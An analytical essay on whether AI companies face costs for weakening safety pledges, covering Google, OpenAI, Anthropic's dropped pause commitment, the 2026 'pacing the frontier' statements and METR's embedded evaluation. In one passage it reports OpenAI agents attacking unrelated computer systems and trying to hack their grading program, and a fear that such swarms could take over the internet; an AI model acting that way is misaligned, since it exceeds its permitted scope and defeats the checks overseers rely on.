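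Google said in April that it used experimental releases to collect feedback from a limited group before the full launch. But TIME points out that Google had already made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. When critics said Google had broken its commitments, a spokesperson called the suggestion "inaccurate".

In August, PauseAI's British branch published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in which 60 legislators accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust". PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 legislators, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside testers, including the AI Security Institute, had checked the model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

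The critics had a stronger case about outside testers than about the missing report. Google said it had tested the model before release, and it had never promised to publish the results on the same day. PauseAI accepts in its background paper that the late report broke only the "spirit" of the commitment to assess risks before release. But in Seoul, Google had promised to explain how outsiders, including governments, were involved in its testing, "if at all". It could have kept that promise in April with one sentence saying that no government had tested the model before release. Instead, it declined to answer reporters' questions and gave the information only after 60 legislators complained.

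The complaint embarrassed Google into disclosing, five months late, a fact it had promised to disclose. Google faced few other consequences. The British minister responsible for technology had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would require companies to share their test results, but the government had since delayed its plans for AI regulation to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach.

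PauseAI UK's choice of Google as a target also had little to do with how serious the breach was. OpenAI's safety report for Deep Research, a tool released in February 2025, and Google's first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro were each 22 days late. PauseAI UK's director told TIME that the group was concerned about other companies too, but had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London. Volunteers could ask their own representatives to sign a letter to a British laboratory, whereas a Californian company could more easily ignore such a letter. If penalties depend on whether campaigners live nearby, executives elsewhere will learn little from them.

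### Altman before the Senate

In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate for much stronger regulation than the commitments OpenAI would sign two months later. Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* quotes him calling for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. He also proposed testing models before release, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. Senators of both parties, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, supported a new agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury's account of the hearing.

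Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee. Asked how harmful a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval would be, he said it would be "disastrous". When a senator raised the more modest idea of having NIST, the US standards agency, set AI standards, he replied, "I don't think we need it", but added that it could help. Both answers are in *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025).

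GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* called this a "striking reversal". It was a reversal, but a slightly smaller one than the quotations suggest. In 2023 Altman wanted licenses only above a certain level of capability, and in 2025 the questioner invited him to condemn something broader. A person could consistently want the first and fear the second. But a license that an agency can refuse or withdraw is a form of prior approval, and if Altman still wanted licensing, the hearing was an obvious place to say so.

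Even so, Altman did not break a promise, because his 2023 proposal was not a pledge. He recommended a law to Congress without saying what OpenAI would do or promising to keep supporting the law. People can still dislike the inconsistency, as American voters did when candidates changed their positions on taxes or abortion. But changing one's mind about a law is easier to defend than breaking a promise, and nobody had relied on Altman's opinion as a rival laboratory might rely on a promise to slow down.

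An oath would not have made Altman's opinion binding. Perjury means saying something under oath that one doesn't believe, so a witness who sincerely favors licensing and sincerely opposes it two years later has told the truth both times. Even if Altman had sworn that OpenAI would never release a model that failed a certain test, and OpenAI later released one, he would have committed perjury only if he had intended to break the promise when he made it, which prosecutors could rarely prove. Lying to Congress without an oath can also be a crime, but prosecutors would face the same difficulty.

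Witnesses are accountable for what they say in testimony about the present and the past. In his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) stated that "binding legal commitments" capped the profits of OpenAI's investors and employees. If that had been a lie, he could have faced prosecution. But the statement described how the company was organized at the time, and OpenAI removed the caps when it reorganized in 2025. Altman also pledged that the company would be "increasingly cautious" in creating and deploying AI, but it is hard to imagine what OpenAI could have done that would clearly have broken that pledge.

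Altman doesn't seem to have suffered in Washington for changing his position. In 2025 he faced "largely friendly and deferential lawmakers" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*). The committee's chair, Ted Cruz, opened the hearing by attacking prior approval and European rules. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst quoted in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. An audience that prefers a speaker's new position has little reason to punish him for abandoning the old one, and Altman was now talking to a different committee under a different president.

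OpenAI has since gone through something close to prior approval. Fortune (2026) reported that in 2026 the company first limited its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners under pressure from the Trump administration, then released them to the public after officials approved. In September, Altman said in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the government had also reviewed a newer model, Astra. He said the review was voluntary, "but we of course did it". It may not have been entirely voluntary, since the Commerce Department had already used export controls to make Anthropic disable two models for a time. OpenAI's conduct has matched what the government in power wanted much more closely than what Altman told the Senate.

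### How companies leave themselves a way out

A company accused of breaking a pledge has its best defense if it can say the pledge didn't apply. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models did better than GPT-4.1 on many tests. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, pointed out that OpenAI had also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model whose safety evaluation had found some risks.

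The wording of the pledges favored OpenAI. The Seoul commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the White House commitments that OpenAI signed were similarly limited. But this threshold rises as models improve. If the most advanced model scores 90 on some scale of danger and a new one scores 80, the company owes no report on the new model, even if experts would have thought a score of 60 alarming when it made the promise.

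Google also said it would publish a full safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, worried that this would leave out versions adapted for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model. Like the word "experimental", the phrase let Google narrow its promise without withdrawing it, so it could keep the goodwill from making it.

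Other companies change the promise itself. The Seoul text says a company's approach "may evolve" as long as the company publishes the change and its reasons. Companies need some clause like this, because a test that seems sensible one year may be useless the next, but they can also use it to drop a test for bad reasons. In the week it released GPT-4.1, OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework that no longer required tests of a model's ability to manipulate people. Some experts praised the company for its openness about the process, while others were alarmed. OpenAI would have had fewer defenders if it had kept the old framework and skipped the test.

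Removing a promise without telling anyone is riskier only if somebody is watching. In early 2025, Anthropic removed a description of its White House commitments from its website. The Midas Project noticed and publicized the change, and within days Anthropic said that it still stood by the commitments and would mention them again, though it had lost very little. The change received more scrutiny than missed emissions targets, which journalists mostly overlooked. A few people comparing old and new versions of web pages can evidently make quiet deletion harder, at least for companies as prominent as Anthropic.

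A promise can also depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's new framework allowed it to consider releasing a highly dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one. The conditions included first checking that relaxing its requirements would not add much to the overall danger, and publicly announcing that it was relaxing them. This makes sense for a single company, because withholding a model protects few people if they can get an equally dangerous one elsewhere.

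The clause is much weaker than it looks when there are many competitors. Suppose OpenAI has four rivals, and each independently has a 20% chance of releasing such a model in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.8^4 \approx 59\%$$

OpenAI would then be free to consider a release in more than half of all years, even though each rival is fairly cautious. If every company has the same clause, a release by the least cautious company frees all the others to consider one. Only the first company to release could have broken a promise, and it may never have made one.

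Most of these loopholes would be easy to close with more exact wording. A company could define release as the moment when the public can use a model, set a date for the report, explain how it will calculate any percentage, and name an outsider to confirm the result. In their letter, the legislators asked Google for the first two. Getting companies to sign such pledges is harder. A company that expects to need a loophole will refuse exact wording, and a government that wants sixteen signatures by the end of a summit has good reason to accept vaguer wording.

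| Statement | How exact it was | What happened | Company's answer | Visible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of computing power, 2023 | A number, but no method of counting | Sources said the team got far less | No comment | Bad press; many safety staff left, partly for other reasons |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Mostly vague | Average score of 52%, based only on what companies published | Varied | None apparent |
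| White House: share information with government | Fairly vague | OpenAI and Anthropic kept it by allowing government tests | – | – |
| Seoul: publish a framework by February 2025 | A clear deadline | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon kept it; xAI's final version was about six months late | xAI promised a revised draft, then missed its own date | None apparent for xAI |
| Seoul: report on tests and outside testers | No deadline; unclear what counted as a release | Google's first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came after 22 days and the testers' names after five months | It was keeping its commitments | Critical letter from 60 legislators |
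| Altman: license powerful AI, 2023 | Clear, but a recommendation and not a pledge | He opposed prior approval in 2025 | Prior approval would be "disastrous" | Some bad press |

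## Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment and the 2026 promises to slow development

Critics accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of missing or stretching their promises. In February 2026, Anthropic took the more unusual step of openly withdrawing its best-known promise, which was to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and the leaders of three rivals publicly agreed within nine hours. These two episodes are the fullest tests so far of whether anyone punishes AI companies for going back on their word.

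### The old promise and its replacement

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. It sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were and set out the safeguards each level required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outran its ability to follow its safety procedures.

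Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), released on February 24, dropped the company's pause commitment. It contains recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", rules for publishing and reviewing "Risk Reports", and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. TIME reported that Anthropic promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

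The old commitment was somewhat unclear because Anthropic ran the tests and judged its own safeguards, but a critic who knew the results could have argued that a model had reached a certain level without a required safeguard. The new condition depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and in a close race they can always conclude they aren't ahead. Anthropic also revised the policy three more times by the end of May, so anyone trying to hold the company to it had four versions to compare in about three months.

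Anthropic said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026)). In a statement to Business Insider, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation (Firstpost, *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*). Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that pausing alone made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead" (Shopifreaks, *Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge to keep pace with rivals* (2026)).

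This is a reasonable argument about whether one company should pause, but a weaker excuse for withdrawing a promise to pause, because competition was what made the promise valuable. If every developer had been willing to stop at the same point, stopping would have put Anthropic at little disadvantage and nobody would have needed its promise. The new information was that other companies and governments hadn't followed as far as Anthropic had hoped. That was only partly true, since GovAI points out that frameworks like Anthropic's had become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

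Anthropic's critics disagreed about how serious the change was. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every laboratory's safety commitments worthless. In the company's defense, it had revised the policy several times before, and it published the change and its reasons. No one outside the company has shown that a model had already met the conditions for a pause when Anthropic removed the commitment.

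Amodei later said that Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models, which it considered too good at cyberattacks to release broadly, in the same month that it removed the pause commitment. Having just built a far more capable model, Anthropic would have had more to lose from a pause than at any time since 2023. The timing doesn't show that the model prompted the change, and a policy revision of this size presumably took months to write. But it is what one would expect if the gain from breaking a pledge grows faster than the penalty.

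### The Pentagon dispute

A few days later, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract for refusing to allow mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the boycott of ChatGPT began. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) recounts that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which also threatened its business with military suppliers.

The Pentagon dispute makes it almost impossible to tell how customers reacted to the withdrawn pause commitment. Suppose the new policy drove away 2% of Claude's users and the stand against the Pentagon attracted 10%. An observer would see an 8% increase and no sign of a penalty. The stand may also have softened the reaction of people who would otherwise have criticized Anthropic loudly, because the company had just accepted a loss for a principle.

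Anthropic kept one public commitment and gave up another within the same week. The simplest explanation is that it had far less to lose by keeping the first. Refusing the Pentagon put a contract and some related business at risk, while a pause could have lost Anthropic its place among the leading developers. Customers could also understand a refusal to build autonomous weapons without knowing anything about capability thresholds. If so, the fact that a company keeps a risky promise in front of a large audience is weak evidence that it will keep a riskier one that few people have read.

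### Signs of a penalty

Investors showed no obvious displeasure. Anthropic raised $30 billion at about the time of the change, though investors had agreed to that before they could react to it. In November it completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If the withdrawn pledge had lowered the share price by 1%, Anthropic would have raised about $810 million less, a difference nobody could have detected.

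Anthropic's relations with people who care about safety got worse. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in the months before its listing. On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters, where Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

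Most of this anger, however, was about recursive self-improvement, which means using AI models to build more capable successors. The protesters wanted it banned, and some of the researchers thought Anthropic was pushing the whole industry toward it. They would probably have objected just as strongly if Anthropic had never promised to pause. The broken promise may have made them quicker to believe the worst of the company, but the record doesn't show by how much.

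Anthropic's influence on policy is harder to judge. In October, its draft AI safety bill leaked and caused a backlash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Critics had good reason to dislike such a bill from any company. Meanwhile, a White House accord on AI endorsed steps similar to those Anthropic had proposed a few weeks earlier, so officials were evidently still willing to use its ideas.

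### Four companies weakened the same promise

Reviewers for the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks.

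Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, mostly using public documents and reporting. The institute also sent the companies a survey, which five completed. Several of the reviewers, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, are well-known researchers and advocates who share the institute's worries. Their views could easily affect how harshly they grade, but matter less to the finding about pause commitments, which anyone can check by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies.

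The grades show that the change had little effect on the companies' standing, even with an audience that wanted pauses. Anthropic ranked first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. Because the ranking is relative, four companies that weaken the same promise don't fall behind one another. The index also covers much more than pledges. Mistral, a French company that got a failing grade, complained that the approach penalized developers who let customers download their models and build their own safeguards.

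Customers face the same difficulty as the reviewers. A customer who wanted to punish Anthropic for dropping its pause commitment would need a comparable product from a company that had kept one. By July, the obvious competitors had all weakened theirs. A company can therefore expect a smaller penalty for breaking a promise after its competitors, or together with them, than for breaking it alone.

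### Holding back a model without a promise

Amodei answered some of the criticism in October. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, had written that Anthropic's response to the anger over its leaked bill was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes Amodei's long reply on X, which listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer.

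The most striking example was the delay of Mythos. Anthropic had the models in February but didn't release them generally until June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense had access. Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also mentioned Anthropic's support for California's SB 53, its refusal to serve firms under Chinese control, and biological safeguards so strict that biologists joke about them and competitors use them as a selling point against Claude.

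A company's list of its own good decisions can't show how often it decided the other way. But the Mythos delay is good evidence that promises are not the only thing that makes AI companies cautious. Anthropic had no pause commitment to break for nearly all of the four months it held the model back. Concern about the harm, fear of lawsuits or a wish to help the defenders first would each explain the delay without any audience cost. A company that keeps a pledge might therefore have behaved the same way without it.

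Amodei did seem to care what Calvin thought. He called Calvin's comments constructive and honest, and conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of his points better. Chief executives don't usually write long public answers to advocacy groups whose opinions don't affect them. But writing the answer took him an hour or two, a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a model.

### The statements of September 12

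Anthropic had already called for a coordinated slowdown by June. On September 12, Amodei made the case at much greater length in a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and this time his competitors joined in. The essay gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because models were helping to build their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

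He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to letting in the evaluators. A reporter can find out whether the evaluators have desks and passwords, and the evaluators can complain in public if they don't. Nobody could check the general call to slow down that way, because Amodei named no rate, date or starting point. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" and that progress would still seem fast. A company could say it was pacing if its models had been doubling in ability every four months and now took four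 and a half, or if it had planned to speed up and decided not to.

The endorsements were even vaguer. Berkowitz (2026) records in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. None of them said in these messages what their own company would stop doing. In an interview published that day, however, Altman said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That was specific and possibly expensive, though a company may have several reasons to postpone a listing.

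David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any law required it. In a post that Berkowitz quotes, he wrote that if they didn't, their statements would be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Regulatory capture here means getting rules written to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

Sacks is an especially telling audience for such a promise because he threatened to hold it against the companies if they raced on, even though he presumably wouldn't have minded the racing itself. He had spent the day arguing that slowing down would let China catch up. But he was only threatening to think worse of two companies whose motives he already doubted, which probably didn't worry them much.

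### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic quickly kept its specific promise. Thirty-three days after the essay, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI followed in mid-November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI had never promised this as specifically as Anthropic had, so it wasn't acting only to avoid breaking a promise.

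In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) offers an explanation for this kind of copying. Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, recruits can reward a company for keeping a pledge, and Anthropic would have had something to lose by breaking this one. But the White House accord had also called for similar steps, and that might have been reason enough for a company that depends on the government's goodwill to take them.

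Amodei's promise may have changed less than it seems, because Anthropic had already decided to give METR access to its data. METR began working with that data on August 12, a month before the essay, for a review that ended on October 29. It studied records and interviewed staff but didn't ask to try unreleased models. The pledge still matters because it turned a temporary arrangement into a continuing one.

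Other critics doubted whether embedded evaluators could restrain AI companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for embedded evaluators, work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose severe fines. Evaluators who earn far less than the engineers beside them may also hope for a job at the company. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models. Refusing payment deals with the most direct conflict of interest, but a company could still withdraw access, and its main reason not to would be the embarrassment.

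### Improving twice as fast

METR published its findings on November 5, two weeks before Anthropic's listing. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Accounts of the study in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) show that the estimate was rough.

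| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how difficult the tasks were | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other companies | 1.4 times |
| The team's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current speedup.

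Amodei called for a slowdown and METR then found his company going twice as fast, but the dates don't support the conclusion that he broke his word. METR's access began 31 days before his essay and ended 47 days after it, and the speedup it measured had been building since October 2025. A laboratory also can't change course in a few weeks when it has already trained its next models. The finding confirms the first of the worries Amodei gave as his reason for slowing down.

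It would also be difficult to catch a company that promised to slow down and didn't. If Anthropic cut its pace by a quarter, from 2 times the old rate to 1.5, a single new estimate couldn't establish the change, because METR's present range already includes 1.5. Repeating the same analysis every few months would help, because an error in the method would affect each estimate in roughly the same way. Even so, a team with months of access may be unable to check a promise to slow down slightly, and a customer would be even less able to.

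METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers speed up. That reason is fair, but Anthropic could use it to justify hiding almost anything about its pace of development. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

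In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in a private version that METR was allowed to read, and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Outsiders without access to the private version could not have known how close to 2 the company's estimate was.

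Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

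Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to pause if a model reached a new danger level before the required safeguards were in place. Less than nine months after the company dropped that commitment, outside evaluators were arguing about whether its July models had crossed a threshold of that kind. Under the old policy, the argument would have been about whether Anthropic had to pause. The old rule might not have applied even then, because the thresholds had changed and Anthropic might have had the safeguards ready. The new policy's published reports and outside reviews made the dispute easier to see, but the policy attached much smaller consequences to it.

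Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing new models. Anthropic published the safety document for Claude Opus 5.5 about two weeks after the September essay. In November it released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, both of which Mowshowitz reviewed that month. The call for pacing allowed technical progress to continue, so these releases don't contradict it. But by late November, ten weeks after the statements, neither company had visibly given up a product.

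### What Anthropic did in November

Amodei published his second essay on November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on using new models to improve their successors, and thresholds that would block models without matching safeguards. He also announced several steps Anthropic was taking alone. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) lists these steps and notes that Amodei called them experiments, not permanent commitments.

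| Step | What would clearly break it | Who could tell |
|---|---|---|
| No use of a new frontier model to improve future models for 14 days after training | Using the model for such research in that time | Staff and embedded evaluators |
| Pretraining of the next model moved from November to January at the earliest | Starting before January | Staff and embedded evaluators |
| More than 100 further technical staff moved to safety and security work | Leaving them where they were, or moving them back | Staff |
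| Restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models | Running those models elsewhere | Security staff, perhaps evaluators |
| No general release of new frontier models until filters against misuse improve | A release without better filters | Anyone can see the release, but few can judge the filters |

Some headlines said that Anthropic had paused the release of its next model, which conflates two of these steps. Amodei delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment" (the essay, quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports the separate pause in releases, which applies to new advanced models. Existing models stay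 on sale, including the one Anthropic had released that same month.

The delay is the most substantial step any company has taken in the name of pacing. Amodei pointed out that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest rival, six weeks would be nearly half its lead. But the delay was hardly a pledge, because by the time Amodei announced it, November was over and most of the first few weeks of delay had already passed. Like money spent on mobilizing an army, the lost weeks may persuade people that Anthropic is serious, but they don't make it any harder for the company to start training in January.

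The 14-day wait is a proper promise, with a number and a clear test, but it asks very little. Amodei thinks the law should require perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. To see what the difference amounts to, suppose that a company trains a new frontier model every 120 days, that its researchers work at 1.8 times their unaided speed with the old model, and that the new one raises this to 2. Without a wait, they do the equivalent of 240 days of unaided work in each cycle. With a 14-day wait, they lose

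$$14 \times (2 - 1.8) = 2.8 \text{ days}$$

or about 1% of the total. A 90-day wait would cost them 18 days, or 7.5%. All these numbers are invented, but the loss will be small whenever the researchers can carry on with a model that is nearly as good.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about the offer. He calculated that it would give humanity only 84 extra days over six generations of models, even if all progress stopped during each wait. He also objected that Amodei would not adopt the longer wait unless competitors had to do the same. This willingness to accept a short delay alone, but a long one only if rivals delay too, follows the reasoning Anthropic gave in February for dropping its pause commitment.

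Amodei made one other promise in his essay, which has attracted less attention. He wrote that he believed AI could be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic's 2023 promise to stop was tied to test results and missing safeguards, whereas this one depended on a change of mind by the people who would lose most from stopping. No outsider could ever show that they had broken it.

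Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement to $106.45, above the $83 at which the company had sold them. The delay was probably not the only reason. Rumors about an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption had circulated over the weekend, and the company published four papers on cryptography the same day, according to The Record. When companies in other industries announced serious emissions targets, their shares tended to fall because investors expected the targets to be expensive. The rise in Anthropic's shares suggests that investors didn't expect these steps to be expensive.

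### Rival explanations

The order of events supports the view that the September promises shaped what followed. Amodei made a public commitment, Sacks and others dared him to honor it, and he let in the evaluators within five weeks and announced a delay within twelve. He also wrote a long reply to Calvin and a second essay listing what Anthropic had done since the first, which suggests that he expects to be held to his word. The case is strongest for the evaluators, because the pledge was exact, many people had heard it, and breaking it would have been easy to report.

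The case is much weaker for the delay. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted it, but he also said the danger had grown since the summer. Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months without having promised to, and it might well have postponed its next training run without a promise too. The critics pressing Anthropic in November were also angry about recursive self-improvement in general, and would have protested outside its offices even if Amodei had written nothing in September. Such pressure can change a company's conduct without being an audience cost.

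Others think the statements were mainly meant to influence lawmakers. The statements came 52 days before the midterm elections, while some members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it hadn't chosen. Karpf thought Amodei was sincere, but observed that all his proposals also benefited Anthropic and that he wasn't worried enough to delay the company's listing.

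The November essay fits only part of this explanation. A company that only wanted to head off regulation would probably not propose giving licensed testers the power to block its models. Amodei also asked that federal law leave states free to go further in most areas, which Mowshowitz (2026) strongly supported in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The voluntary steps came after the election, too late to be an election-season trick. But Anthropic already does much of what the law would require, so the rules would burden it less than some competitors, and it could want regulation while also wanting to write the rules itself.

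On the evidence up to early December, the promise probably had some effect on the evaluators' access and no demonstrable effect on the pace of development. January will be more informative. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. If it extends the delay while OpenAI moves ahead, it will be giving up something valuable that its investors can measure. If it begins training on schedule and METR's on-site staff report that the promised security work is unfinished, there will finally be a clear, documented breach by a well-known company.
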